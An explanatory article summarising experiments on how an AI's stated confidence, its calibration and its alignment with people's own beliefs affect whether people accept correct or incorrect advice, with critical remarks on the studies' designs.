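People who rely on a machine's stated confidence can be misled when that confidence is inaccurate. Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues gave 184 people 20 hard logic puzzles with five possible answers each (*Too Sure for Our Own Good*, in the 2026 proceedings of the AI conference AAAI). In a pilot study, people working alone had solved about 26% of the puzzles. Participants in the main study answered each puzzle, saw advice from a simulated AI labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could then change their answer. The advice was right for half of the puzzles.

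For eight puzzles, the researchers labeled correct advice as high confidence and wrong advice as low confidence. For seven, they reversed the labels. They labeled the advice for the other five as medium confidence.

| | Fitting labels | Reversed labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gain in accuracy from the advice | 20 points | 2 points |
| Index of giving up a right answer for wrong advice | 0.14 | 0.46 |
| Index of rejecting right advice after a wrong answer | 0.54 | 6.29 |

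An index above 1 means participants made the harmful choice more often than the good one. Reversed labels made people accept more wrong advice and reject far more correct advice, so the labels didn't simply raise or lower trust overall.

Fregosi and colleagues suggest that participants may have sensed when the confidence didn't fit the advice, but the results can be explained without this. People who follow advice labelled "high" and ignore advice labelled "low" will do well when the labels fit and badly when they don't. For wrong advice, the index simply compares low-confidence with high-confidence advice, because the label fits wrong advice only when it is "low".

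The fitting labels, which the researchers call "calibrated", always showed high confidence when the advice was right and low confidence when it was wrong. The reversed labels did the opposite. A machine that is calibrated in the usual sense is still sometimes confident and wrong, so the benefit of a real system's confidence will usually fall somewhere between these two extremes. The puzzles also differed between the conditions and always came in the same order, so some of the gap could reflect their difficulty.

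Even perfectly calibrated confidence can be of limited use if it fits badly with what people already believe. *Human-Alignment Influences the Utility of AI-assisted Decision Making* (Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez, 2025) studied this with 703 people playing a card game. In each round, the game drew one card from a pile of 65 red and black cards. Participants saw 21 cards from the pile and guessed the colour of the drawn card. They then saw the AI's probability that it was red and could change their guess.

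The machine's probabilities were calibrated in the three main groups, but the researchers controlled which cards people saw. In one group, the researchers tended to show too few red cards when the pile had more red than the machine's probability implied, and too many when it had less. So among piles with the same machine probability, those that looked reddest to participants were usually the least red. Corvelo Benz and Gomez Rodriguez call this poor alignment, meaning that one card can be less likely to be red than another even though both the person and the machine are at least as confident that it is red.

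In this group, participants whose first guess was not the best one were at least 15 percentage points less likely to correct it than those in the two better-aligned groups. For a fourth group, the researchers used data from other participants to adjust the machine's figures for people's own confidence. This improved the final guesses by only about two points.

The larger difference may have arisen because, in the poorly aligned group, the cards and the machine's figure could both point to the wrong colour, leaving people with nothing to correct them. In one of the better-aligned groups, the researchers biased the cards away from the machine's figure, so whenever that bias misled a participant about the more common colour, the machine's figure pointed to the right one. Part of the benefit of alignment in this game therefore came from the person and the machine making different mistakes.

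Researchers can also try to correct people's confidence in their own answers. In a second experiment by Cau and Spano, 159 people made 20 income predictions and then learned whether they were overconfident, underconfident or well calibrated. Those who made 20 more predictions without AI became neither more accurate nor better calibrated. Participants who gave their own answer and then saw an AI's advice improved on both, but Cau and Spano attribute this to people agreeing too much with the AI's answers and confidence levels. If so, a poorly calibrated AI would probably have made their calibration worse.
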